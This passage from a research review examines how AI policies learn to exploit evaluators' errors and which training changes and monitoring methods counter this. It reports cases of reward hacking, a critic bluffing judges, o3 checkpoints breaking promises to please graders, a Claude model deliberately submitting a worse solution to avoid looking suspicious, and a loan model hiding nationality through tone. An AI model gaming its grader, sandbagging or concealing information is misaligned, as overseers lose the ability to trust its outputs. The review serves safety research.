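The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not. Carro and colleagues point out that the AI judges probably already knew many of the facts and so had less to gain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better judges in general. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human participants before and after the debate.

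The study also leaves open how people would cope with a critic like Bob. A human judge might dismiss a critique written in capital letters but still give in to one that sounded calm and expert. The debaters were told to defend a statement, but they had never trained on human verdicts, so they had no chance to learn which arguments mislead people. The statements were also simple facts, so judges had no long chain of reasoning to follow.

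### What debate does to the incentive

Adding a critic gives someone a reason to find the proposer's hidden mistakes, but the critic earns just as much from making the judge reject a correct answer. In the terms of the accept-or-reject model, with q as the chance that Alice is correct,

Bob's expected reward = q × FNR + (1 − q)(1 − FPR)

Suppose Alice is right 75 percent of the time. If Bob exposes all her mistakes and never gets a correct answer rejected, he earns 0.25 points per debate. If he also persuades the judge to reject a fifth of her correct answers, he earns 0.40. When Alice is right 95 percent of the time, honest criticism earns Bob only 0.05 points, while bluffing the judge into rejecting a fifth of her correct answers adds 0.19.

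As Alice improves, Bob therefore has less to gain from honesty and more to gain from exploiting the judge. This may partly explain why critics turned to spurious attacks on problems that the proposer could mostly solve. The pattern is reversed for a model working alone, which has the most to gain from misleading the judge when it is usually wrong.

Alice's reward for replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is still 1 − FNR − FPR. Suppose that without a critic, the judge accepts 60 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, so the reward is 0.35 points. If a critic gets the judge to accept only 30 percent of wrong answers but reject 15 percent of correct ones, the reward rises to 0.55. If the critic instead gets the judge to reject 95 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of correct ones, the reward falls to 0.05, even though the judge now accepts almost no wrong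 answers.

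## Do models learn a general preference for what is hard to judge?

Alice's imaginary verdicts fooled the judge in the DeepMind experiments, and convoluted code with no answer in it fooled the judge in Meta's *Gaia2* work. There are at least three explanations of what a policy learns in cases like these:

- It learns separate tricks, each tied to one judge or one kind of task.
- It learns a general aim of pleasing whoever grades it, which leads to hard-to-judge work wherever that pays.
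- It learns no such preference, and its work is hard to judge only because it can't do the task properly.

Only a policy with a general preference for what is hard to judge would look for the weak points of a judge it had never encountered. A chess engine running search-contempt looks for positions that its opponent will misjudge, but its programmer built in that behavior.

### The case for separate tricks

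A policy can learn to exploit a judge without any concept of one. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat that circled for points but had no concept of a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This earns reward without the model having to reason about how anyone scores its work.

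Specific tricks may also be easier to learn than a general preference for what is hard to judge. Cruz, Pona and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that this kind of training favours features a model can easily pick out. A model can tell whether a program contains nested loops more easily than it can tell whether a particular judge will misread them. If nested loops confuse its judge, the model may simply learn to write them.

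A general preference for what is hard to judge might also be too rare at the start for training to reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an agent that can keep using a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer. When the agent rarely tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Reasoning about a judge's mistakes could disappear in the same way if a simpler trick already works.

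But the same experiments show that learning can spread beyond the actions that earned reward. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the task's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often the agent had tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended instead on whether the run as a whole had learned to switch. These decisions were all closely related, so generalizing among them is a much smaller step than generalizing from one judge's weaknesses to another's.

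### Why varied training could favour a general aim

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 10,000 attempts, which is plenty for a model to learn a trick that works only there. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 100. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit needed at least 234 rewards to become established, so a trick that worked in only one of the 1,000 environments would probably never become established, whereas working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all of them.

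*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The diversity needed depends on how rare such reasoning is initially. When both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, so making the reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

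Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Even if training does make a model want to please its grader, its work need not be opaque. Such a model gains from writing densely only when density raises its chance of approval, and the accept-or-reject model implies that this is often false for strong models. Meinke describes a model that could make a program pass its tests by writing the expected results into it, but decides against this because a grader would probably notice. In that case, the model behaves exactly as the developers intended. Redwood Research's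 *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks, so evidence that a model is interested in graders would not show which motivation it has.

### Opacity without a preference

The less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have been only a by-product of the model's failure to find general solutions. Training can also favor complex answers under a perfect judge if they are correct more often than simple ones. Suppose a model writes 50 long answers, of which 25 are correct, and 50 short ones, of which 15 are correct. A perfect judge rewards the 40 correct answers. Long answers make up 50 percent of the attempts but 62.5 percent of the rewarded answers, so training makes the model write more of them.

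*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect with a simple simulated policy. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, so a trait that the researchers added had no effect on it. The trait still became more common during training when it tended to occur in better actions, and less common when it tended to occur in worse ones. The researchers tracked these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

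A developer can predict some changes of this kind without assuming that the model has any aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much of an advantage it had under the reward. These quantities resemble the two factors in exposure. The developers used such predictions to reduce unwanted habits such as needless formatting. Such predictions don't rule out a general aim, since a habit of thinking about the grader would also have a starting frequency and an advantage.

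### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues taught models that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

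The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model had no examples to imitate. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

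Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The method has four steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
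3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. Subtract the rate of comprehensions in the second copy from the rate in the first.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model's behaviour favours users.

The two preferences must conflict because in early experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models guessed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and so used comprehensions.

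Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

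### How later checkpoints behaved

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies on different sets of documents and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. Their behavior changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

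The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The researchers suggest that the latter two sets may have prompted less reward-seeking, or that the models may have recalled the documents less often.

They also tested a preference with moral weight. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

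| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed that rate much more. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

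Training a model to hack its rewards also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research's reward-hacking version of the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This is some evidence that the models learned more than a set of separate tricks, because the test used harmless style choices unrelated to the hacks.

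The result may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both findings could be correct if reward-seeking depends on how long or how varied the training is, but a failed replication on one model can't show which difference matters.

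### From pleasing a grader to seeking its mistakes

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues measured a preference for complexity. For the purposes of the experiment, a comprehension was no harder to judge than a loop, and the documents described what the grader liked but not where it made mistakes. A model could closely follow a grader's stated preferences without looking for where the grader is likely to err.

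Some evidence from newer models comes closer to showing a general preference. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments that are easy to exploit and those that are not, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward.

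A model would need information like this to steer towards situations where a judge is likely to err. But a model can recognise an exploitable environment without preferring it, and an environment can be exploitable for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as an answer file left in plain view. A model that reasons about its grader may also avoid looking suspicious. In another case the paper cites, a Claude model gained access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

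### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Judges often get complex work wrong, so a model that chooses such work could be favoring either complexity or the likelihood of judge error. To tell which, an experiment would have to vary the two independently.

Suppose a model solves programming problems and chooses whether to submit each solution as a short program or a sprawling one. A separate tool then writes the program in the chosen form without changing what it does, so both forms are equally likely to be correct. The judge runs a full set of tests, but the researchers make it give some wrong verdicts. It accepts 40 percent of incorrect programs in one form and 10 percent in the other, and rejects 5 percent of correct programs in both.

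If half the solutions are correct, the leniently judged form earns 0.675 points on average and the other earns 0.525. The researchers would train one group of models with a judge that is lenient on sprawling programs, a second with a judge that is lenient on short ones, and a third with a judge that errs equally often on both. The third group would show whether models drift towards sprawling programs without any reward for doing so.

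Training would probably lead the first group to choose sprawling programs because those get more reward. Researchers could not tell from that alone what the models had learned, so they would stop training and introduce a new judge that is lenient on short programs. The models would need information about this leniency, such as a list of the new judge's past verdicts alongside the correct ones. Training should include a similar list for the old judge, so that this kind of input is already familiar.

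For models trained with the judge that was lenient on sprawling programs, the explanations make different predictions:

| Test after training | Separate tricks | Pleasing the grader | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new judge is lenient on short programs | Keep choosing sprawling programs | Switch to short programs | Choose both about equally |
| The task is to write arguments, and the judge is lenient on short ones | No preference, or long arguments if the habit has spread | Choose short arguments | No preference |
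| The models write programs freely, and the judge makes no errors | Sprawling programs, even for easy problems | No added complexity | Tangled programs mainly for problems they can't solve |

A model that prefers judge error should choose whichever kind of work the judge gets wrong more often, even when that work is simple. If the model only has a habit of writing complex programs, it should keep writing them, although it now loses 0.15 points per answer by doing so. The first choices after the swap matter most, because further training would eventually teach any of the models to choose short programs.

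The by-product column assumes the models never learned to choose the lenient form. If they did, the by-product explanation would fail for these models but might still account for tangled code in ordinary training, where the difference in reward may be much smaller. The researchers should therefore also try error rates close to those of real judges.

Finding that a model writes more tangled code on harder problems would not be enough to show that it prefers what is hard to judge. A grader-pleasing model gains 0.24 points per answer from the lenient form when it is right 20 percent of the time, but only 0.015 when it is right 95 percent of the time, so it would seek lenient judging mostly on hard problems. A model with no such preference would also write its worst code on those problems.

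The researchers could repeat the experiment with 50 training judges that have different weaknesses. If varied training favours general strategies, the resulting models should follow a new judge's errors more often than models trained with one judge. But this training would directly reward them for reading the list of past verdicts, so switching to the right form of program would be weaker evidence of a general aim than choosing the right form of argument on the unfamiliar writing task.

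A list of a judge's mistakes might also make a capable model suspect it is being tested. The researchers could instead adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of a model on documents in which graders overlook faults in sprawling code, and another on documents in which graders overlook faults in short code. In both sets, users would care only whether the code works. The difference in how often the two copies write sprawling code would measure how much the model's choices follow the graders' errors. Comparing that difference at early and late checkpoints would show whether the tendency had grown during training.

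## Which changes to training remove the reward for being hard to judge?

A policy learns to be hard to judge, whether through separate tricks or as a general aim, because this earns reward. Debate is meant to remove that reward by adding a critic, but developers can also change what they reward, when the judge decides, or how far ahead the policy learns to look.

The accept-or-reject model lets us compare these changes. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 40 percent of wrong answers and 75 percent of correct ones when they were dense, compared with 10 and 95 percent when they were clear. Suppose one change to training lowers the rates for dense answers to 10 and 70 percent, and another lowers them to 10 and 45 percent. Both changes remove the incentive to write densely. But some hard problems may have no simple answer. On those problems, replacing a wrong dense answer with a correct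 one gains the policy 0.60 points after the first change but only 0.35 after the second, the same as before either change. A change therefore works well if it lowers acceptance of wrong opaque work more than acceptance of correct opaque work.

A judge who merely rejects more of the correct dense answers doesn't deter an agent that writes densely only when it is wrong.

### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

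Training with a perfect judge can still produce work that people struggle to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The opacity was a by-product of training, since the reward came from an answer key and the model could not raise its reward by confusing anyone.

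The remedy was a game in which a large model, the prover, also has to convince a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", and the training alternates between the two models:

1. The researchers train the verifier to predict which solutions are correct, using a mixture of the prover's correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They train the prover. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
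3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct but it misread the problem. It multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

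The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions to accept fewer wrong answers, while the helpful prover learns to write correct answers in a form the verifier accepts. The benefit carried over to people, which suggests that small models and hurried people share some weaknesses. Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, and by the end they did about as well as on solutions the model wrote before reinforcement learning. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

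Kirchner and colleagues' method improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correct answers alone, a loss they call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the resulting accuracies at 60 and 80 percent, respectively.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these problems.

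They also tried dropping the roles and rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier, which they retrained between rounds. This is close to RLHF with a regularly updated reward model. The verifier became harder to fool, but contractors got no better at judging the solutions, again in a flawed pilot study. Retraining a judge on the policy's latest misleading outputs may therefore make the judge harder to fool without making the work clearer to people.

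Kim and Lee divided the work between two models so that making solutions easier to check wouldn't reduce accuracy. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. With Llama-2 models of 7 billion parameters, the solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems and the translator on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single prover trained in the original way. Part of that gap may exist because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily.

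The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its argument need not reflect how the solver reached it. It also has to defend the solver's wrong answers. Kim and Lee used the answer key to penalise the translator when those defences were especially convincing.

Both methods therefore need correct answers during training, and a developer who has those answers could reward correctness directly. The methods help with tasks that lack known answers only if the model also writes clearly on those tasks, which neither study tested. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an alternative called Self-Proving Models, in which a verifier with fixed, hand-written rules questions the model about each answer it gives during use. The rules must reject wrong answers from any model, however capable. Such rules would leave no verifier errors to exploit, but the approach works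 only for tasks where someone can write them.

### Paying less when judges are unsure

Without an answer key, a developer can still reduce the reward when there is reason to doubt the judge's score. One sign of doubt is disagreement within an ensemble, meaning several judges or reward models that score the same answer. Suppose three judges score four answers out of 10, and the reward is their average score minus the standard deviation. (The scores are invented.)

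| Answer | Scores | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Dense and wrong, two judges fooled | 9, 8, 4 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Dense and correct, one judge follows it | 9, 5, 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Dense and wrong, all judges fooled | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The penalty lowers the reward for a wrong answer that fooled two of the three judges, but also for a correct answer that only one could follow. It does nothing about a mistake that all three share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a broader discount that also counts inconsistency among the human raters, which training normally ignores once the reward model has learned from their ratings. If raters disagree more about difficult work, this discount would also lower the reward for difficult work that is correct.

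*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some hacks survived because every member made similar mistakes.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains the limit by splitting the judges' errors into a shared part and an individual part. Suppose an answer deserves 5, and three judges give it 9, 7 and 5. On average they overrate it by 2 points, which is the shared part. The individual parts are +2, 0 and −2, which cancel in the average. If the judges gave the answer 7, 5 and 3 instead, they would disagree by the same amount, but their average would be right. Disagreement therefore can't reveal the shared error, which is the part a policy can exploit.

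*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training on grade-school mathematics. With several evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly than with one. Accuracy improved at first, but then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator.

A newer method leaves disputed answers out of training instead of marking them down. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using two AI judges who rated each answer from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. The method uses two kinds of doubt:

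- *Doubt within a judge.* The program reads the probability the judge gives to each rating and weights the judge's average rating by 1/(1 + variance). A judge who is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. One who is torn equally between 2 and 4 has an average of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is about 3.67.
- *Doubt between judges.* If the two ratings differ by more than a set amount, 1.2 points in the medical experiment, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average for the other answers to that question. The answer's advantage is then zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

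| Judges used in training | Score on HealthBench, a medical test |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, disputed answers left out | 0.364 |

Combining the judges helped only after the researchers left out the disputed answers. With a different pair of judges, plain averaging scored 0.307, which was between the results for each judge alone. Leaving out about 5 percent of answers raised the score to 0.347.

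The gains may be less reliable than they look. In a smaller test with that pair, leaving out 5 percent of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but leaving out 2 percent lowered it to 0.273 and leaving out 14 percent lowered it to 0.251. Ignoring 2 percent of answers seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so the training runs may differ a good deal by chance. The margins of error for HealthBench cover differences between questions but not between runs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Liu and colleagues did five runs for each method, and the gain over the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406) was not statistically significant.

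Leaving disputed answers out of training, instead of marking them down, avoids pushing the policy away from good but difficult work. However, the policy doesn't learn from that work either. On the scientific questions, the best setting excluded 24 percent of answers. If these were mostly the difficult ones, the policy would learn mainly from work that was easy to judge. Leaving out disputed answers also means the policy isn't penalized for a misleading answer that only one judge sees through, even though the disagreement is evidence of a problem. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard cases where only one judge notices a safety issue.

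A much simpler fix is to penalize length, which judges often overrate. When gpt-oss-120b was the only judge, training raised the share of answers longer than 4,000 characters from about 4 percent to 97 percent. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly. The penalty doesn't depend on judges disagreeing, but it would also discourage long answers to questions that need them.

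Judges can share doubts as well as mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when AI judges doubt answers to questions they can't answer themselves, the model they train learns to refuse those questions. Using a jury of judges doesn't remove the effect. In the accept-or-reject model, judges often reject correct answers to difficult questions, so the policy gains little by attempting them, even when it could answer correctly.

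Developers can also constrain the policy without changing the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a penalty that steers training away from regions where small changes to the policy would change its reward sharply. Without the penalty, a model trained on mathematics with a small AI judge began filling its answers with brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. With the penalty, training with a weaker judge matched the results of training with a stronger judge and no penalty. The penalty works if exploits tend to produce sharp changes in reward. The paper acknowledges that with some rewards it could even cause hacking. One example might be the reward from a judge who reliably approves of a wide range of dense answers.

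### Judging after the outcome

A judge who is unsure about an answer can sometimes wait to see what happens before rating it. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people who used the assistant trained on these hindsight ratings regretted far fewer purchases. During training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a choice, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing it.

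The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because it has no access to the conversation and the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by sounding better. If the simulation wrongly shows that a product is suitable, it does so regardless of what the assistant said. A policy can't learn to trigger these errors, just as it can't learn to trigger random ones.

Liang and colleagues also measured how well people's choices served them. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, and those who used the hindsight version averaged 0.43.

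Hindsight ratings can reduce both kinds of error, because a false claim that sounded good loses its reward and honest advice that disappointed the customer at first may gain some. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, where higher is better, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

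Later ratings help only if the outcome reveals the mistake. Customers in the human study who bought nothing got no further information, so their later ratings would not expose an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant in the simulations by Williams and colleagues learned to do this. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many stages. For example, a fault in a program might matter only years later. To predict that, a simulator would have to examine the program, and the policy could then learn to write programs that the simulator misjudges.

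### Removing the payoff from later mistakes

A policy that acts in several steps can use an early step to make a later one harder to judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to remove this incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

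where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. The overseer looks ahead, but training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for passing them. In an invented example, thorough tests earn 0.9 points and the program passes 60 percent of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests also earn 0.9 because they are technically correct, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.4 points. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests themselves, which earn 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour the trivial ones.

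The results fit this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and programs that scored well on them but poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same rewards for each step. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

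In a second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The data was invented so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with doubt, then rejected the applications that sounded doubtful. With MONA, it did about as well as a model can without using nationality. When the monitor was once accidentally set to reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the model still used tone. It seems to have avoided mentioning nationality from the start, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

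MONA addresses only one of the three forms of steering, in which the model chooses situations where the evaluator will err later. It does not stop the model from giving a single answer that is hard to judge. In the programming test, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. The model also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

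MONA rules out good surprises along with bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move wouldn't have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. In the accept-or-reject model, MONA can make training reject opaque plans that are correct as well as those that are wrong, which is worthwhile only if the wrong ones are common or dangerous enough.

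A developer can look for a compromise by letting training consider a few future steps. In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera and be rewarded for pushing in two. The further ahead the agent optimized, the more likely it was to block the camera. But when the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent had to optimize further ahead to do the task at all.

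MONA also conflicts with hindsight feedback. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a separate, fixed model made the decision. The policy learned to pass nationality to that model through tone, and the hacking returned. They argue that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. The shopping study doesn't contradict this, because the assistant couldn't change whether a television had the feature a customer wanted. Hindsight seems safer when the policy can't influence how the outcome is measured.

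The overseer's approval is expensive to collect, so developers would probably train a model to predict it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world. According to data released with the original study, an agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera 91.5 percent of the time. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and completed the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. With learned approval, the best agent also never hacked, but it completed the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has probably not had time to learn the hack either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

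### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed evaluator but describe it to the model. During training, each prompt includes a label describing the evaluator who will decide the reward. When people use the model, the label describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model learns how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator, and can extend this to an evaluator better than any encountered in training.

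In one experiment, the model saw a user's answer to a one-digit sum and had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Honesty earns more at s = 0.6, and agreement earns more at s = 1.4. A model that can't see s has to respond the same way in both cases, and it loses little by always agreeing, since agreement also earns full reward whenever the user is right.

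The researchers then tested the models with a label for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a level they had left out of training. The model trained with labels accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for one trained without them and 47.6 percent for one trained with randomly shuffled labels. Its overall accuracy was 73.8 percent, up from 51.5 percent without labels. But these are averages over nine runs, and in three of them the model never learned to use the label and kept agreeing with users.

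In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. An AI grader found the model even-handed on 64.8 percent of topics, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without labels. The model had scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop. However, the original model refused more often, in 8.7 percent of cases compared with 0.5 percent.

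For opaque work, a label might describe a reviewer who spends three minutes on a program and runs two tests, and a later label might describe one who checks every line. Nobody has tried this. Developers would have to know which mistakes their reviewers make, because a label can't correct for a weakness it doesn't describe. The model would also have to know what a better reviewer would find.

Unlike the other methods, this one leaves the judge's error rates and the policy's rewards unchanged, so wrong opaque work still earns as much reward during training. The developers rely on the new label to keep the model from producing such work. If the model instead infers from the situation that a hurried reviewer will read its code, it has already learned in training what such a reviewer rewards.

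## How could developers notice that a model is exploiting evaluators' errors?

Changes to training can fail, so developers also need a way to notice when a model is misleading its judge. They can't tell from the reward alone, because it can rise by the same amount whether the model becomes more misleading or more accurate. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 percent of its correct answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 69.5 percent of all answers. If the model becomes more misleading and the judge starts accepting 20 percent of its wrong answers, overall acceptance rises to 72.5 percent. It would rise just as much if the judge's error rates stayed the same and the model's accuracy improved to 73.5 percent.

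Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the judge's error rates throughout training. Kenton and colleagues could do this for their debate judge because every problem had an answer key. Without a key, developers can regularly sample outputs at random and have people recheck them using slower, better methods. For example, an expert might spend a day checking a program that the original evaluator judged in ten minutes.

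### How many outputs to recheck

Rechecking only the outputs the judge accepted would take less work, but the result could be misleading, because the share of wrong answers among them also rises when the model becomes less accurate. In the example, this share is 4.3 percent at first and 8.3 percent after the judge's false positive rate doubles. If the judge stayed the same but the model became right only half the time, the share would be 9.5 percent. To measure the false positive rate itself, developers have to find the wrong outputs among both the accepted and the rejected ones.

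To detect a rise in the false positive rate from a to b, they need about this many wrong outputs in each period:

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²

Here p is the average of a and b. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10 to 20 percent, n is about 200. If 30 percent of outputs are wrong, developers have to recheck about 660 outputs per period to find 200 wrong ones. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent takes nearly 2,300 rechecks per period.

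Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Testing at the 1 percent level lowers that chance to 18 percent but raises the number of rechecks from 660 to about 990.

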